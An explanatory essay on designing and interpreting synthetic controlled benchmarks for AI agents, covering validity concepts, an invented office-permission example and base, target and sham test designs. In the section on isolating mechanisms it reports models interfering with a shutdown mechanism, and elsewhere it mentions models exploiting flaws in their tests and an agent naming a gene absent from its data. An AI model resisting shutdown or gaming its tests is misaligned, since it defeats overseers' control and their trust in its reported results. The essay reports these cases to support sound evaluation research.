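# Synthetic controlled benchmarks for AI agents: building them, auditing them and judging what they show

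## What a synthetic controlled benchmark is

A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. In a synthetic controlled benchmark, its builders invent the test situations and decide both what varies between them and what counts as correct. For example, they might test an agent in an office where the files and colleagues exist only for the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the text-producing systems on which most agents run. About 41% of the benchmarks used constructed tasks, such as questions about a fictional conversation, and 28.5% used nothing else. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Anyone who builds or reviews a synthetic benchmark has to decide how far its results apply to real situations.

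### The parts of an agent benchmark

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over several steps, taking an action, reading the result and using it to choose the next action. *Agentic AI*, an introductory page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), emphasizes independent decisions and adaptation to changing environments, a description that is hard to test as it stands. Hamin and Edelman, also writing for NIST, come closer to what testers do when they say that agent evaluations test whether models can "use tools in a multi-turn feedback loop". A tool is any function that the model may call, for example to search a mailbox or delete a file. The agent's harness is the software that carries out these calls and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that a score always reflects the model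 and its harness together.

The parts of an agent benchmark include tasks, an environment and tools. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) builds these around imitations of three products of the Chinese company Tencent: a game, a music service and a meeting planner. Each of its 323 tasks is a request in ordinary language. For example, a user might ask to add the unavailable songs from their favourites without saying which songs those are. The environment is the world in which the agent acts, here a database of invented artists, playlists, employees and meeting rooms that changes as the agent works. The agent's tools let it search for songs or create meetings but don't let it view the database directly, so it has to find the unavailable songs itself.

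The last part is the verifier, the program, model or person that decides whether an agent's run succeeded. In E-Bench, a second language model with full access to the database wrote each task, carried it out on a copy and recorded what changed. A program then compares the tested agent's changes with that record. This addresses a problem specific to agents, which can report work they have not done. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

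An item is a test situation together with its instructions, environment and expected outcome. Testers usually run each item several times, because the same agent may succeed once and fail the next time. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the strongest model succeeded in 73.8% of runs on average, but every model succeeded in all three runs on fewer than 60% of the tasks.

Some benchmarks also need someone for the agent to talk to. In tests of customer service, a second language model often plays the customer and supplies details when the agent asks for them. The benchmark's designers have to write this simulated user too, and its manner and patience can affect how well the agent does.

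The verifier also checks only for outcomes its designers thought of. Anthropic describes an airline task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and got the customer a better result than the expected one, but the benchmark scored the run as a failure.

### Why authors invent the situations

The most obvious advantage of a synthetic benchmark is that its designers know the answers. *AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that analyse company data. Representative company data is rarely public, so the designers wrote specifications for fictional companies and generated the data from them. One is a travel agency whose polished advertising pictures get more clicks than its casual photographs. Polish has no direct effect in the rule that produces the clicks; the agency used polished pictures more often for popular subjects such as festivals.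 An analyst who missed this might recommend more polish, but the gap shrinks from 8.35% to 3.88% when pictures of the same subject are compared. With a real agency's records, people could keep arguing about the cause, whereas the designers of this benchmark wrote the rule and can mark an agent's explanation right or wrong.

*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) links the answers to the situations even more closely. It tests how well one model directs a team of helper models, and the same scripts produce the files the team works on, the correct answers and the checks. If the authors change a figure in a file, they can regenerate the answer with it.

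Inventing the material also lets researchers change one thing and hold everything else fixed, which nobody could do on the public web. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small internets with 15,476 articles about invented people, products and events. The agent searches them to answer a question. In one condition the search works normally, and in the other a single false but plausible article appears at the top of the first page of results, while all the truthful articles stay available. The false article cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 65.1% to 18.2%. If the questions were about real events, a model might remember the answers from its training, and the search results would hardly matter. To guard against this, Shah and Ozgur invented the facts and dropped every question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts.

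Synthetic benchmarks also have practical advantages. Zheng and colleagues point out that benchmarks on real systems are expensive to annotate, are restricted by privacy rules and become unstable as the underlying services change. A test that modifies a live service is also hard to reset, whereas an invented database can be restored to its starting state before every run. And some events are too rare or too harmful to wait for. For example, a company can't safely use its real accounts to test whether its agent would delete files after losing permission to do so.

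The drawback of this control is that the designers' choices replace facts about the world. In the *Synthetic Web* experiments, 43% of the websites have low credibility because Shah and Ozgur set the share at that level. The large drop in GPT-5's accuracy is good evidence that one well-placed falsehood can mislead the model, but it doesn't measure how often a falsehood reaches the top of real search results. Shah and Ozgur call the invented setting "complementary to real-web evaluation, not a replacement".

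There is also a less visible drawback. *Keep it real*, a paper on experimental method in neuroscience, recalls an old objection that experiments with a few hand-picked variables tend to impose relations among them that do not occur in nature. In a real office, urgent requests may come mostly from senior people and contain more mistakes. An author who varies urgency, seniority and mistakes independently gets a cleaner comparison, but the simulated office loses those correlations.

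### Internal, construct and external validity

Researchers have separate words for the ways in which a conclusion from a test can fail.

Internal validity concerns whether the change the experimenters made caused the difference they measured. Shah and Ozgur have a strong case that theirs did, because they compare runs in the same invented worlds with and without the false article. If they had also given the agent different instructions in the two conditions, either change could have caused the drop in accuracy.

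A construct is the property that a test is meant to measure, such as honesty or respect for withdrawn permission. Construct validity, as Bean and colleagues define it, is the degree to which a score is evidence about that property. Xiong and colleagues want to measure how well a model manages other models. They give every manager the same helper models so that better helpers cannot explain a better score. They also deduct points when a manager gives a helper access to files that the helper never opens. Unused access can reasonably be seen as careless management, but if a good manager sometimes grants access to a folder in case it turns out to matter, part of the score measures something other than management skill. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

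*The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) describes external validity as the question of whether a result from one set of conditions and one group of participants generalises to other people, tasks and situations. A well-controlled experiment can give a clear result without showing that it generalises. For example, an agent that reliably books rooms in E-Bench's imitation of a meeting planner might not do so in a company whose calendars are out of date.

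### What "ecological validity" means

Critics of invented tests often say that the tests lack ecological validity. The term comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who used it for something much narrower. *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience*, a commentary on the same debate, explains his meaning with an observer who guesses a stranger's age. The ecological validity of a visible cue is the correlation between that cue and the stranger's actual age. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two quantities vary together. Ecological validity in this sense is a property of cues and the world, and doesn't depend on any experiment.

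Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, reports preliminary correlations from magazine photographs. An object's height in the picture correlated at about .6 with its real distance, which makes height a fairly useful cue to depth. Brightness correlated with distance at only about .2.

Brunswik used the term "representative design" for the demand that experiments should resemble life. He thought psychologists sampled people carefully but took hardly any care in sampling situations. In one of his studies, an assistant stopped a student at random moments in her day, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. The situations were thus a sample of her surroundings, much as survey respondents are a sample of a population.

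Brunswik's example of what goes wrong otherwise is a depth perception test that military doctors gave recruits in the Second World War. Recruits had to line up two or three rods at equal distance, and the test removed nearly every depth cue except the one that comes from having two eyes. The results had no appreciable correlation with how well flyers judged depth in tasks such as landing an aircraft. Brunswik thought this was because the cues in the test and the cues on a runway had almost nothing in common.

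Later writers merged the two ideas. In *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”* (2021), Kihlstrom says that the psychologist Martin Orne adapted the term to mean that findings generalise to the world outside the laboratory. Kihlstrom accepts both uses because, he argues, the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment itself. The OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, defines the term in the broad sense and treats the change in meaning as harmless. Holleman and colleagues, however, find that researchers seldom say what they mean by the term and often use it to dismiss experiments they dislike. They ask authors to name the particular context they care about instead of appealing to "the real world".

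Their advice is sound, and the term is too well established among benchmark authors to avoid. Zheng and colleagues credit tests on live services with high ecological validity, and Kłeczek and colleagues say they checked their fictional companies for it. From here on, ecological validity means how closely the test situation resembles the situations someone wants to apply the conclusion to, so a claim of ecological validity must name those situations. For example, the imitation meeting planner may closely resemble a small firm's calendar but hardly resemble a hospital's.

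Resemblance also differs from external validity, since a lifelike test can still predict performance badly. Brunswik thought that a test that looks unrelated to the real task may be preferable to one that looks similar if it predicts performance better.

### An invented example

In an invented example, an office agent can read a company's mail and manage its shared drive. A manager gives it permission to delete a shared folder from a finished project, then withdraws the permission before the agent does so. The agent should now leave the folder alone.

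A team of researchers believes that agents often miss such changes. The team builds a permission-checking module, which is software in the harness that searches recent messages before each deletion for signs that an earlier permission has lapsed. To decide what the module should look for, the researchers list ways permission can lapse. For instance, the manager may take it back in a later message, or it may have been good only until a date that has passed.

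They then write a benchmark from the same list to compare a plain agent with one that has the module. The benchmark has 12 scenario families, each a group of items made from one underlying situation by changing names, numbers or wording. Each family has 10 variants, so there are 120 items. The construct is respect for withdrawn permission. The verifier checks whether the folder is still there when the agent has finished.

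Suppose that the agent with the module spares the folder far more often than the plain agent. The researchers still could not conclude that their module makes agents respect withdrawn permission, let alone that offices should install it, because the list was a shared blueprint, meaning that they built both the module and the items from it. If permission can lapse in a way the team never thought of, the module does not check for it and none of the 120 items contains it. A module that recognised only the cases on the list might therefore score as well as one that recognised withdrawn permission in any form, and the researchers could not tell from their results which one they had built.

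## Choosing the claim: a test of a mechanism or a prediction about real use

The team with the permission-checking module could report that an agent sometimes deletes a folder after losing permission, that the module makes this rarer, that one agent handles permission better than another, or that office agents make this mistake in a certain share of cases. These claims need different evidence, so the team should choose among them before it writes any items.

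### Four claims and the evidence for each

A possibility claim states that a behaviour can occur. One run is enough to support it, if someone checks what the agent actually did. Such a claim can justify drastic action. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026), a Microsoft position paper on testing agent-based products, argues that if a model once gives usable help with building a chemical weapon, that may be reason enough to restrict access, and that measuring how often it does so would add little. But a hundred runs without a failure do not show that the failure cannot happen.

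A causal claim is a claim that changing one factor changes an agent's behaviour. Testing it requires matched runs that differ only in that factor, and enough of them to rule out chance. A benchmark that tests such a claim is a mechanism probe, and it doesn't show how often the effect occurs in real use. Shah and Ozgur's experiment with a false search result is an example of a mechanism probe.

To support a comparative claim that one system is better than another, researchers have to test both on the same tasks under the same scoring rules. They also have to justify their mix of tasks, because changing the mix can reverse the ranking.

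A prevalence claim states how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Palia and colleagues list what this takes: a defined population of situations, a way of sampling from it, an account of how often users meet the relevant situation, a denominator, and some treatment of cases that depend on one another. Authors who invent their situations have not sampled from a population, so they need external validation, which means checking the benchmark's conclusion against evidence they did not construct, such as deployment records or other people's tasks.

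Invented numbers for the permission example show how much the claims differ. Suppose the manager withdraws permission in a later message in 60 of the 120 items, and the permission expires on a set date in the other 60. The table gives the share of items in which each agent wrongly deletes the folder. The last column applies the same rates to an imaginary office where nine in ten permissions that end are withdrawn by message.

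| Agent (invented numbers) | Message items | Date items | Whole benchmark | Imaginary office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 20% | 90% | 55% | 27% |
| Plain agent with module | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Rival agent | 40% | 50% | 45% | 41% |

The module cuts wrongful deletions from 55% to 5% on the same items, which is good evidence that it causes the reduction on those items. But the 55% depends on the team's decision to write equal numbers of message and date items, so it doesn't estimate the rate in any office. In the imaginary office, the plain agent's rate would be 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27%, and the module's advantage would shrink from 50 percentage points to 22. The comparative claim is even less reliable, because the rival agent does better than the plain agent on the benchmark but worse in the office.

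Even the 27% is a rate per lapse. In an office where permission lapses before a planned deletion twice a month, the plain agent would wrongly delete about one folder every two months, while in an office with 40 such lapses a month, it would wrongly delete about eleven folders a month. The benchmark doesn't show which office is more typical. The calculation also assumes that agents treat each kind of lapse in the office exactly as they did in the test, and the team has no evidence for that either.

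### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

A mechanism probe can be worthwhile even if it does not predict real use. The psychologist Douglas Mook made a similar case for laboratory experiments in *In defense of external invalidity* (1983). Critics often dismiss these experiments because their results may not generalise to the real world, but Mook replied that experimenters often do not intend them to. Instead, they create the conditions under which a theory predicts a result and check whether it occurs. If it does not, that counts against the theory, however odd the conditions were.

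Mook described four aims for which an artificial setting is acceptable or even preferable. An experimenter may want to find out whether something can happen, even if it rarely does, or to test a theory's prediction about what will happen in the laboratory. Another aim is to show that an effect appears even under unnatural conditions that ought to prevent it, which makes the finding stronger. The fourth is to study what happens under conditions that exist only in the laboratory.

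These aims carry over well to agents. In Shah and Ozgur's invented internets, all the truthful articles stayed available to the agent, so it could easily have discovered the false one. The result is more striking because the agent was misled anyway. For the permission example, suppose the team's theory is that agents delete folders wrongly because they do not reread their messages before acting. The theory predicts that an agent forced to reread them will make fewer wrongful deletions. If forced rereading did not help even in a small, tidy test mailbox, the theory would be in serious doubt, and the team would have learned this without studying real offices.

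Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, counts Mook among the writers who had pointed out how contemporary experimental psychology differs from the older behaviourist kind. Chow observes that both friends and critics still judged experiments by the older view of science.

### When the artificial setting produces the effect

The possibility that the setting created the effect is a stronger objection than lack of realism. Persson and Wallin (2012) develop this objection in *Why internal validity is not prior to external validity*, arguing that researchers sometimes cannot understand what happened inside an experiment without knowing about the world outside it. This contradicts the common view that researchers first establish that one thing caused another inside the experiment, and only then ask whether it does so elsewhere.

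The main example is overconfidence. Psychologists asked people questions such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. People were right less often than they expected. The result was robust, but it disappeared when researchers drew the questions at random from a representative set. One explanation is that people who don't know an answer judge their confidence by how well they think they know the subject in general, which misleads them if the experimenter has picked unusually hard questions.

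Other critics blamed the confidence scale, which did not go below 50%. Someone who is guessing gets about half the answers right, so any error in their reported confidence has to be overconfidence. The early experimenters had measured a real gap between confidence and accuracy, but on either explanation they were wrong about its cause.

The permission benchmark has a similar weakness. Permission has lapsed in all 120 items, so an agent that never deleted anything would get a perfect score. If the module works mainly by making the agent hesitant, its effect will look like respect for withdrawn permission. The team could detect this by adding sham versions, which make a similar change to an item but should not alter the correct behaviour.

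The size of the mailbox could matter too. The module will probably find the message that withdraws permission in a test mailbox of 20 messages, but it may miss that message in a real mailbox of 20,000, and then the module would make no difference. This is a worse problem than a wrong estimate of frequency, because the causal claim would be false for that office.

Mook's defence holds for possibility claims, for theories that make a prediction about the tested conditions, and for causal claims limited to those conditions, such as "the module reduced wrongful deletions on these items". Persson and Wallin's objection applies once authors use the result to explain behaviour in general. "The module makes agents respect withdrawn permission" covers mailboxes and managers that were not in the test, and it attributes the improvement to a cause that the test may not have isolated. Most authors want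 to make the general claim, so they should find out which features of the test the effect depends on, for example by enlarging the mailbox or adding items in which permission still holds. If the effect persists, the general claim becomes more credible, although the authors still have no estimate of how often the problem occurs.

Psychologists have studied how often laboratory effects hold up outside the laboratory. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Craig Anderson and colleagues compared laboratory and field research on 38 topics in 1999 and found a lot of agreement. Mitchell (2012) repeated the exercise with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) and again found a strong correlation overall, but with considerable variation. Both projects could include only topics that researchers had studied repeatedly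 in both settings, which probably favours robust effects, and their subjects were people rather than AI agents. The findings are a reason not to dismiss artificial tests as a class, but they don't show that the results of any particular test will hold outside the laboratory.

Superficial realism may also be the wrong goal. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), which draws on laboratory research on aggression, argues that whether results generalise depends more on what the situation means to participants than on how realistic it looks. Similarly, a model may recognise a realistic-looking situation as a test, which Palia and colleagues list as a further complication for generalising.

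### What benchmark papers usually support

Bean and colleagues' review shows roughly how often authors collect the evidence these claims need. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522 papers and kept 445. For each one, the reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about what its authors set out to measure, how they chose and scored the tasks, and what they concluded.

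Most papers (78.2%) defined the property they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned a contested property, such as harmlessness. So only about two papers in five gave a widely accepted definition. The permission team would also have to decide, for instance, whether an agent respects withdrawn permission if it moves the folder to an archive instead of deleting it.

The figures on sampling bear most directly on claims about prevalence. In 12.3% of the papers, all the items came from datasets that were easy to obtain, and in another 27.0%, some did. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics exams that forbid calculators. Examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Only 7.0% of the papers relied entirely on random sampling, and even random sampling does not support a claim about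 prevalence if the researchers defined the set of tasks they sampled from.

Causal and comparative claims depend more on statistics, since a small difference between two agents may be due to chance. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Comparing a benchmark with a more realistic setting comes closest to external validation, and 31.2% of the papers did this.

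These percentages are approximate. A second reviewer also read 46 of the papers, and agreement was moderate, at .524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, and its papers end in 2024, so it covers few recent agent benchmarks.

Authors nevertheless tend to write as if they had the stronger evidence. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. For example, they credit a model that does well on a set of mathematics problems with "mathematical reasoning". Kearns adds that users and policymakers care about the general ability and hardly at all about the particular test. This may explain why authors are tempted to make the larger claim.

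### Control or realism: two papers from 2026

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) say openly that they chose control over realism. They study how agents that keep a memory across many conversations become less reliable as that memory grows. Their benchmark, AgingBench, generates histories of 50 to 200 sessions by planting facts in ordinary-looking conversations. In one history, the user mentions a library membership number in passing, and later sessions contain twelve other people's numbers. The agent has to recall the user's own number at several checkpoints.

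Zhu and colleagues defend their controlled design on the grounds that records of real use would mix the ageing of memory with everything else that changes. They do not claim to capture the full distribution of real users' behaviour. The design lets them isolate the effect of a single change. In one test, they replaced the model that maintains the agent's memory, making the switch at session 30, and compared the outcome with an otherwise identical run that kept the original model. For a memory system that keeps rewriting its own summary, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the newer Haiku 5.5 cut the share of stored facts that survived to the end by 64 percentage points. A company that noticed such a loss after an upgrade would struggle to identify the cause if it had also changed its prompts and tools that month.

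The AgingBench results also show why comparative claims are fragile. With GPT-4o mini, a memory system called MemoryOS kept every planted fact but gave an outdated value for 87% of the facts that had changed. The system that rewrites its summary gave an outdated value for only 19%, but lost 88% of the facts that had stayed the same. Which system is better depends on how often a user's circumstances change, which AgingBench was not built to measure.

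Zhu and colleagues come closest to a claim about deployment when they vary the form of the question. The usual test asks directly for a fact, such as the name of the user's nutritionist. In the other form, the user asks the agent to draft an email to the nutritionist, so the agent has to realise that it needs the name. Accuracy was lower on these indirect requests, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that scores on direct questions are a rough upper bound on reliability in deployment. The experiment shows that direct questions make recall easier, but a deployed agent could still do better than that bound. The planted histories may make recall harder than it is in real use, since few people discuss twelve other people's library numbers with an assistant. Zhu and colleagues leave checking their findings against records from real use to future work.

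Palia and colleagues, by contrast, want evaluators to start with a decision about a particular product, such as whether to release it to certain users, and collect the evidence that decision requires. Results for a model do not automatically carry over to a product built on it, because the product's access controls may prevent some harms and its tools may create others. In the permission example, a wrongful deletion is a nuisance if the shared drive keeps deleted folders for a month, but much more serious if the agent can also empty the bin. The benchmark's verifier gives the same result in both cases because it checks only whether the folder is still there.

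Palia and colleagues warn that "discovery is not prevalence". Testers often search for situations in which an agent fails, so the share of failures they find partly reflects how hard they searched. The argument is convincing, but the paper contains no experiment and relies on its authors' experience, earlier research and twelve illustrative products. Palia and colleagues also admit that it is hard to show how common failures are in real use before release, when realistic users and rare events may not be observable yet, and that privacy rules can restrict access to the data afterwards.

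The two papers are compatible if each result is used for a decision it suits. An engineer repairing a memory system needs to know what makes it lose facts, and Zhu and colleagues' comparisons are better suited to that than a year of messy records. A company deciding whether to let an agent manage customers' accounts needs to know how often it will fail and what the failures will cost. AgingBench can help the company decide what to look for, but the company has to collect its own evidence.

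### Wording the claim

Authors often overclaim through small wording choices. They drop the conditions of the test, write "agents" instead of naming the agents tested, or turn a measured difference into advice. The pairs below use the invented permission numbers.

| Place and type of claim | Overclaim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, possibility | "Office agents ignore withdrawn permission." | "The plain agent deleted the folder in 66 of 120 invented situations in which permission had lapsed." |
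| Abstract, causal | "Our module makes agents respect withdrawn permission." | "On items written from the same list of failure types as the module, it cut wrongful deletions from 55% to 5%." |
| Abstract, comparative | "The rival agent is safer than the plain agent." | "The rival agent made fewer wrongful deletions on an equal mix of items, but twice as many when permission was withdrawn by message." |
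| Conclusion, prevalence | "Agents mishandle more than half of all withdrawn permissions." | "We did not measure how often permission lapses in real offices or how often agents then fail." |
| Conclusion, advice | "Companies should install the module before they deploy office agents." | "The results justify a trial of the module on real deletion requests, with a person confirming each deletion." |

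The supported versions are longer and less exciting, but they can still be firm. "Cut wrongful deletions from 55% to 5%" is a strong causal statement, and the team should not weaken it to "may help" merely because it has no data from offices. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), similarly notes that a study can offer strong evidence that an intervention works and weak evidence that the result extends to other models. It applies the same distinction when it describes cases in which advanced models exploited flaws in their tests, adding that these are "not prevalence estimates".

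Caveats also have to appear where people will read them. Zhu and colleagues explain in an appendix that they did not try to reproduce the distribution of real behaviour, but in their abstract they conclude that reliable deployment requires testing agents over their whole lifespan. It would be more careful to say in the abstract that memory failures grew over long generated histories, which gives developers of long-lived agents reason to test for them.

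Palia and colleagues suggest ending an evaluation by stating what the evidence supports, under which conditions, and what it leaves open. The permission team might write, "The module reduced wrongful deletions by this agent on 120 invented items, all with lapsed permission. We do not know whether it recognises kinds of lapse not on our list, or how often it would block a deletion the manager still wanted."

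## Building comparisons that isolate one mechanism

The 120 invented items cannot distinguish a module that recognises withdrawn permission from one that only blocks deletions, and adding more items of the same kind would not help. The team needs items on which the two modules behave differently.

Researchers had a similar problem when several models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task. The models might have been trying to preserve themselves, or they might have treated the task as more important than the instruction to allow shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting when researchers told it explicitly that allowing shutdown came first. A clearer instruction should have made little difference if self-preservation had caused the resistance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports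 that an instruction to comply reduced interference to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

### Base, target and sham versions

A team can write each item in three versions: a base version without the change under study, a target version with a change that should alter the correct behaviour, and a sham version.

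In the permission example, the manager has asked the agent to delete the folder. In the base version no further message arrives, so the agent should go ahead. In the target version the manager withdraws permission. In the sham version the manager writes that Thursday's meeting has moved to another room, which has no bearing on the folder. The table shows what four very simple agents would do.

| Invented agent | No notice (base) | Withdrawal notice (target) | Irrelevant notice (sham) |
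|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct behaviour* | *Delete* | *Keep* | *Delete* |
| Always deletes | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| Never deletes | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Stops at any notice | Deletes | Keeps | Keeps |
| Stops only at withdrawal | Deletes | Keeps | Deletes |

On the withdrawal version alone, the last three agents all score 100%. The agent that never deletes fails the base version, and the agent that stops at any notice fails the version with the irrelevant notice.

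The scoring rule also matters. If the team averaged over the three versions, the agent that always deletes would score 67% without reading any messages. The team can avoid this by giving credit only when an agent gets all three versions of an item right, in which case only the last agent would score above zero.

In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) recommend calculating in advance how well a system could score while ignoring the relevant input. They had models read a scale from a ruler in a video, and relabelled the ruler so that three different scales were correct equally often. A model that ignored the ruler could be right at most a third of the time.

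They also prove that one kind of change, however strong, can never show that a system uses several inputs. The proof concerns numerical outputs, but the same limit applies to the table. An agent that stops at any notice will tie with one that reads the notice, no matter how emphatically the manager withdraws permission, so a different kind of item is needed to separate them.

A message about a meeting room is an easy sham, but shams that involve real permissions can be much harder. *ResidualAuth* (2026) builds pairs of histories in which an administrator lets a manager use a channel and the manager passes this permission on to an agent. The agent then gets a second permission for the same channel, from the administrator in one history and from the manager in the other. Later the administrator revokes the manager's permission. The agent may still post only if its second permission came from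 the administrator. The revocation is the same in both histories, so an agent that always stops after a revocation, or always ignores it, fails one of the two.

The team should also decide beforehand which result would count against its own module, as *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) recommends for experiments on how models reason. Suppose the module stops 95% of deletions after a withdrawal and 90% after an irrelevant notice (both numbers are invented). The module would then mostly be making the agent hesitate. If it stopped only 5% of deletions after an irrelevant notice, that explanation would be hard to defend.

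### A formal test of the design

*Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a test that researchers can apply before they run any model. The test requires a finite list of policies, H, where a policy is a complete rule for how an agent answers each input. It also requires the set of observations the researchers plan to collect, O, and a property of interest, τ. The property has a value for each policy, for example 1 if the policy respects withdrawn permission and 0 if it does not.

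Two policies are equivalent on O if they give the same answers to everything in O. By the theorem, O identifies τ if and only if no two policies in H with different values of τ are equivalent on O.

To prove this, suppose two policies differ in τ but give the same answers on O. Any method that infers τ from those answers must return the same value for both, so it is wrong about at least one of them. If no such pair exists, all policies that fit a given set of answers share one value of τ, so the researchers can pick any policy on the list that fits the observed answers and read off the correct value.

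By the theorem, the withdrawal version is not enough on its own, because the agent in the table that never deletes gets the same result as the agent that stops only at withdrawal. The withdrawal and irrelevant-notice versions are enough together, because only the agent that stops only at withdrawal keeps the folder after the withdrawal and deletes it after the irrelevant notice. The agent that never deletes and the agent that stops at any notice still get the same results as each other, but this doesn't matter here, since neither respects withdrawn permission in the intended sense. The team needs the base version only if it also wants to know which of these two faults an agent has.

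The theorem does not depend on sample size, so if the planned observations cannot separate two policies, running the same items a thousand times will not separate them either.

Reading the agent's transcript does not solve the problem. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove that for any recorded run, there could be two agents that produce exactly that run but respond differently once the evidence changes. A grader that sees only that run must give both agents the same score.

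### Seven policies and 36 observations

Luo and colleagues tried their test on small logic problems. Each problem gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and a solver program computes the right answer. Every problem has a base, a target and a sham version. The model answers A, B or C, and the researchers assign the three meanings to the letters in all six possible orders, which exposes any preference for one letter. They read the answer in two ways, by having the model write a letter and by comparing the probabilities it gives to the three letters. This makes 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 observations per problem, which they call cells.

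Their list contains seven policies. The ideal policy answers the base problem correctly, changes its answer when the target edit requires it, and keeps its answer after the sham edit, regardless of the lettering or way of answering. The other six include one that never changes its answer, one that changes it after any edit, and one that updates correctly only under some letterings.

| Observations collected | Cells | Distinguishable groups of policies | Rivals that tie with the ideal policy |
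|---|---|---|---|
| Base version only | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Add target version | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Add sham version | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Add second way of answering | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Add all six letterings | 36 | 7 | 0 |

On base problems alone, all seven policies look the same. The full design separates them completely, but removing any one of its four additions lets at least one other policy tie with the ideal policy again.

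Two well-chosen cells are enough to separate the ideal policy from every rival. Luo and colleagues searched for the smallest sets of cells that do this and found 26 pairs. Each pair has one target problem, which the model answers by writing a letter, and one sham problem, which the researchers score by probabilities. A pair can therefore cover both kinds of edit and both ways of answering, and it includes a lettering on which the partial updater fails. The remaining cells mostly repeat comparisons already in the pair.

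A minimal design with only two observations is useful for testing agents, because a single run can be expensive. But if either observation fails, for instance because the verifier misreads an answer, the comparison fails too.

### What the models did

Luo and colleagues also tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of problems in which the right answer changed in every possible direction, the models answered 62.0% of the base problems correctly, but their rate of selective response was only 32.4%. A selective response requires correct base and target answers and an unchanged answer after the sham edit.

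The gap exists partly because getting three answers right is harder than getting one right. An agent guessing at random would score about 33% on the base problems and 4% on the combined measure. An earlier pilot is more informative because it shows where the models failed. In the 232 cases with a correct base answer, they kept that answer after the sham edit 91.8% of the time, but changed it correctly after the target edit only 16.8% of the time. They mostly repeated their base answer, which would have looked like stability in a test with only base and sham versions.

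Both models are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, but Zhang and Li found a similar gap in newer agents that analyse biological data. They made versions of the data files with the evidence intact, deleted or reversed. Agents running Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly, and 83% without any data. When Zhang and Li gave credit only to agents that also reacted to deleted evidence and followed reversed evidence, the score fell to 41%. In one run the agent noticed that the file did not contain the gene in question but named that gene anyway, because it was the only option left.

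Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their target and sham edits differ in length, wording and type, which weakens the comparison. The target edit replaces a fact that the answer depends on, while the sham edit adds an unrelated fact. Two reviewers agreed on the correct answer to all 96 edited problems they checked, but this shows only that the answers are right. A model might respond differently to a replaced fact and an added one for reasons unrelated to logic, so the results describe how the models behaved under these edits but don't isolate the effect of a change in meaning.

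The guarantee also covers only the policies on the list. Suppose the permission team adds a fifth agent, which stops whenever a message contains the word "withdraw". It deletes when there is no notice, keeps the folder after a withdrawal and ignores the message about the meeting room, so it passes all three versions. To catch it, the team could have the manager withdraw permission for a different folder, in which case the agent should still delete the original one. The manager could also withdraw permission without using the word, by writing "please leave the folder where it is after all". A sixth agent that follows some other wrong rule might still pass these new versions too.

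The theorem doesn't specify which rivals to list, so the test's value depends on how inventive the team is in proposing them. A reviewer who suspects a shortcut can write it as a policy and check whether the published items would detect it.

### Matching documents and histories

Two further studies use shams that closely match the versions they control for. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) examines agents that may come across the answer to a test question while searching for information. If an agent scores better after finding the answer, the improvement could come from the answer itself or from having one more document to read.

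Luo and Peng ran each question in three conditions. The clean condition includes only the information the benchmark allows. In the true condition, one document also contains a sentence with the correct answer. The decoy condition uses the same sentence in the same document, but with a wrong answer. The wrong answer has the same type as the correct one and about the same length, so one person's name replaces another.

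Llama-3.1-8B answered 53.0% of the questions correctly in the clean condition, 70.9% with the true document and 45.0% with the decoy. Across three models, accuracy was 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the true document than with the decoy. If an extra document had helped merely by prompting the model to look at the question again, the decoy should have helped too, but it lowered every model's score. The difference therefore combines the benefit of a right answer with the harm of a wrong one, and Luo and Peng say that this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

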